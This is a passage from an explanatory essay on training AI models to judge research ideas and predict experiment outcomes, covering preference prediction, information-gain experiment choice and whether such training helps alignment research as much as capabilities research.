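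On new requests, the researchers preferred their own model's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time. Each predictor also predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time, so much of what it learned was not specific to one person. The predictors that Gu and colleagues trained on AI models' ratings were much less accurate for the two researchers, at 46% to 67%, though those predictors had been given different information about each idea.

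*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), by Fan, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and then learns how much weight each researcher gives them. It needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum-computing researchers. Two researchers can agree on every fact about two proposals and still choose differently because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose proposal A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, while B scores 3 and 5. A researcher who counts novelty twice prefers A by 12 to 11, and one who counts generality twice prefers B by 13 to 9.

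Fan and colleagues use hindsight to improve how a system scores research proposals. During training, a "teacher" model is given evidence that appeared after each proposal, such as results and follow-up papers, and rewrites the scoring rules where they went wrong. For example, if unsupported boasts often earned proposals high novelty scores, the teacher could change the rules to require better evidence of novelty. The system then judges new proposals without hindsight. This could help alignment research, where important evidence about a direction often arrives late. However, the hindsight used here includes citations and the community's reactions, so popularity can still influence the scores.

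A personal model could save a good research leader a lot of time. It would also give a leader with a mistaken view of the field an unlimited supply of ideas that fit that view.

### Learning from experiments

In a forum discussion of research taste, one participant suggested training AIs to predict the outcomes of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any person could practice on. The predictions would be checked against actual results, which don't depend on what anyone hoped. This training would meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions wherever the results follow regular patterns.

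In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing ideas in a published AI paper did better on most of the benchmarks where the paper compared them. Before training, the model was right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. After training on 6,000 pairs of ideas, and with a tool for finding earlier papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

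The researchers also gave 45 pairs to experts in language processing. The majority vote of five experts per pair was right 48.9% of the time, and the model was right 64.4% of the time. The difference is only seven pairs, so the size of the model's advantage is uncertain. On unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tested, the model scored 63.6%. This figure is more realistic for an agent choosing among its own ideas, because published papers seldom feature a new method that lost the comparison. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on public leaderboards also matched or beat leading models at such forecasts.

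Training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering gave 48% accuracy, no better than guessing. Gong and colleagues likewise got better results by training directly on the answers. This is awkward for alignment research because these models give only a verdict, whereas a colleague who calls a direction hopeless can give reasons that others can check.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved a model's predictions by showing it records of past experiments, without retraining it. They gathered 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research setups, which took about 172,000 hours on high-end processors. Claude Opus 5 read some of the records and predicted how much other proposed changes would improve a system. The records raised the average correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking from 0.51 to 0.77, where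 1 is perfect agreement. On a different group of tests, records from other setups raised it less, from 0.63 to 0.73.

Access to records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of model. Of 13 models tested on one setup, the weakest with records ranked experiments better than the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. In a simulated research project limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found by an agent with records from the same setup was 15.8% larger than the best found by an agent that started without records.

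Records of past experiments can also mislead. A simple statistical method used past experiments with Muon, a rule for updating a network's weights, to predict that a variant of Muon would help in a setup called Nanochat. The variant made performance worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 had predicted the result almost exactly without any records. A researcher who remembers that something worked elsewhere can make the same mistake as the statistical method if they forget why it worked.

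### Choosing experiments for what they reveal

Wang, Liu and colleagues choose the experiments with the largest predicted gain. This makes sense for improving a system, but a researcher testing whether a direction is wrong needs experiments that could show that it is. The forum participant proposed using the predictions to estimate how much researchers would learn from each experiment, and skipping experiments whose results are already clear.

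Suppose the lie detector's builders are 80% sure that it detects lies and think there is a 20% chance that it has only learned a style of phrasing. If they tested it again on lies told on instruction, it would probably get about 97% right in either case, so they would learn nothing about which is true.

They could instead test it on calm lies. Suppose a real lie detector would pass this test 90% of the time, and a phrasing detector 10% of the time. The overall chance of a pass is then 74%. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no result with probability p, measured in bits, is

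H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.83 bits at 74%. If the builders knew what the detector had learned, they would still be uncertain by 0.47 bits, since either kind could give a surprising result. The difference, 0.36 bits, is what they can expect to learn about the detector. A pass would raise their confidence from 80% to 97%, and a failure would lower it to 31%.

Under a rule that favors predicted gain, the builders might skip both tests and spend the time raising the score from 388 to 395. Under the information rule, they would choose the test with the calm lies, but only because they had already thought of the phrasing explanation. If that explanation were not on their list, they would calculate that both tests were worthless.

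### Research logs

Published papers leave out most of what a researcher learns from failure. Full logs would include the ideas that a team dropped, the bugs that looked like discoveries and the reasons for each change of plan. Wang, Liu and colleagues want to train dedicated models on large and varied collections of experimental records, and a developer could add records of everything its researchers and agents do. Anthropic's test on 129 moments when a researcher took a detour used a small sample of such material.

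An AI trained on research logs would learn tactical taste much faster than strategic taste. Suppose a company has logs from 200 researchers who each finish two projects a year. After five years, it has logs of 2,000 projects, each with perhaps a thousand small decisions. That gives two million examples of choosing the next step but only 2,000 of choosing a project, and many of those projects would belong to the same few research directions.

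The labels would also be wrong wherever a failure went unnoticed. If half of the wrong directions in the logs look like successes, a model trained on the logs will learn to recommend similar directions. Developers could reduce this problem by reassessing old projects using later evidence, as Fan and colleagues do with proposals. A model would learn something very different from the log of a 2023 project on sparse autoencoders if its training data also included the 2025 comparisons.

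### One direction, several verdicts

We can roughly test all these signals by considering how a model trained on each would have answered someone who asked in mid-2024 whether the field should keep improving sparse autoencoders.

| Training signal | What it would have reflected in mid-2024 | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Well-known results and a growing number of follow-up papers | Continue |
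| Publication decisions | A popular topic with steady, measurable progress | Continue |
| Later papers | More new designs over the following months | Continue |
| One researcher's ratings | That researcher's hopes or doubts | Depends on the researcher |
| Experiments on reconstruction | New designs beating old ones | Continue |
| Experiments on practical tasks | Early comparisons in which simpler methods won | Doubtful |

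These verdicts are guesses based on what each signal measures. The first three signals would have favored the direction because researchers were working on it, and they would have favored it equally if it had later succeeded.

Experiments appear twice because their results depend on what is being compared. Wen, Si and colleagues took their pairs from comparisons that papers had already made. For autoencoders in 2024, those were often comparisons of reconstruction accuracy. A model trained on them would have learned from real results, but only about what the field had chosen to measure. It would have become good at picking the next autoencoder design, but nothing in its training would have led it to suggest a linear probe.

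If researchers had chosen experiments by how much they expected to learn, they might have compared autoencoders with probes sooner. But researchers who were nearly certain that autoencoders would do better would have expected to learn little from the comparison. A predictor that assigned autoencoders a lower chance of success might have given them a better reason to run it.

### From checkable judgments to fuzzy ones

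Developers can train judgment most easily where results are quick and clear. Researchers still disagree about whether that judgment carries over to fuzzy questions, such as which alignment problem matters most.

TASTE, a test by Baig and colleagues, measures judgment about safety proposals. One reader objected that it sounded like a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models at everything. One of the researchers replied that taste in work that is easy to check and in work that is hard to check may be quite different abilities. Developers will train the first kind anyway, because benchmarks for it are easy to build. A test like TASTE can show whether the second kind improves too.

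The researcher suspected that training a model on one hard-to-check benchmark has a limited effect on its judgment elsewhere, because otherwise models would probably be much better at hard-to-check tasks already. But the researcher also saw a risk that a large collection of these benchmarks would help developers find training methods that do generalize.

Attempts to train judgment that carries over to new fields have had mixed results so far. When Tong and colleagues trained their judge only on computer science papers, it also improved at predicting citations in mathematics and physics. Gong and colleagues' management models did less well in other social sciences, where the best averaged 37.9%, compared with 55.0% in management and 25% for guessing. In both cases, the models were predicting the same kind of signal in a new field, which is easier than going from predicting experimental results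 to judging the importance of a problem.

A more direct test would be to train a model to predict the results of experiments and measure its judgment of safety proposals before and after that training. TASTE is too small for this, and a useful version would need several hundred pairs.

Even if judgment carries over, the same training could speed up capabilities research as much as alignment research. Wang, Liu and colleagues' nine setups all measure how well or how fast a model performs, not whether it behaves as intended. The TASTE researcher argued that safety researchers would gain more from better ways of collecting human judgments than capabilities researchers would, because more of their work depends on such judgments, but conceded that capabilities research also involves judgments that are hard to check.

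Better judgment can speed up both capabilities and alignment research, so the relative gain matters. Suppose it doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes alignment research only 1.2 times as fast. By the time developers build a given future model, alignment researchers will have made only 60% of the progress they would otherwise have made. If both speeds doubled, alignment researchers would have made the same progress by that point, in half the time. Training on experimental results could easily produce the first outcome, because capabilities research has more results that researchers can check.
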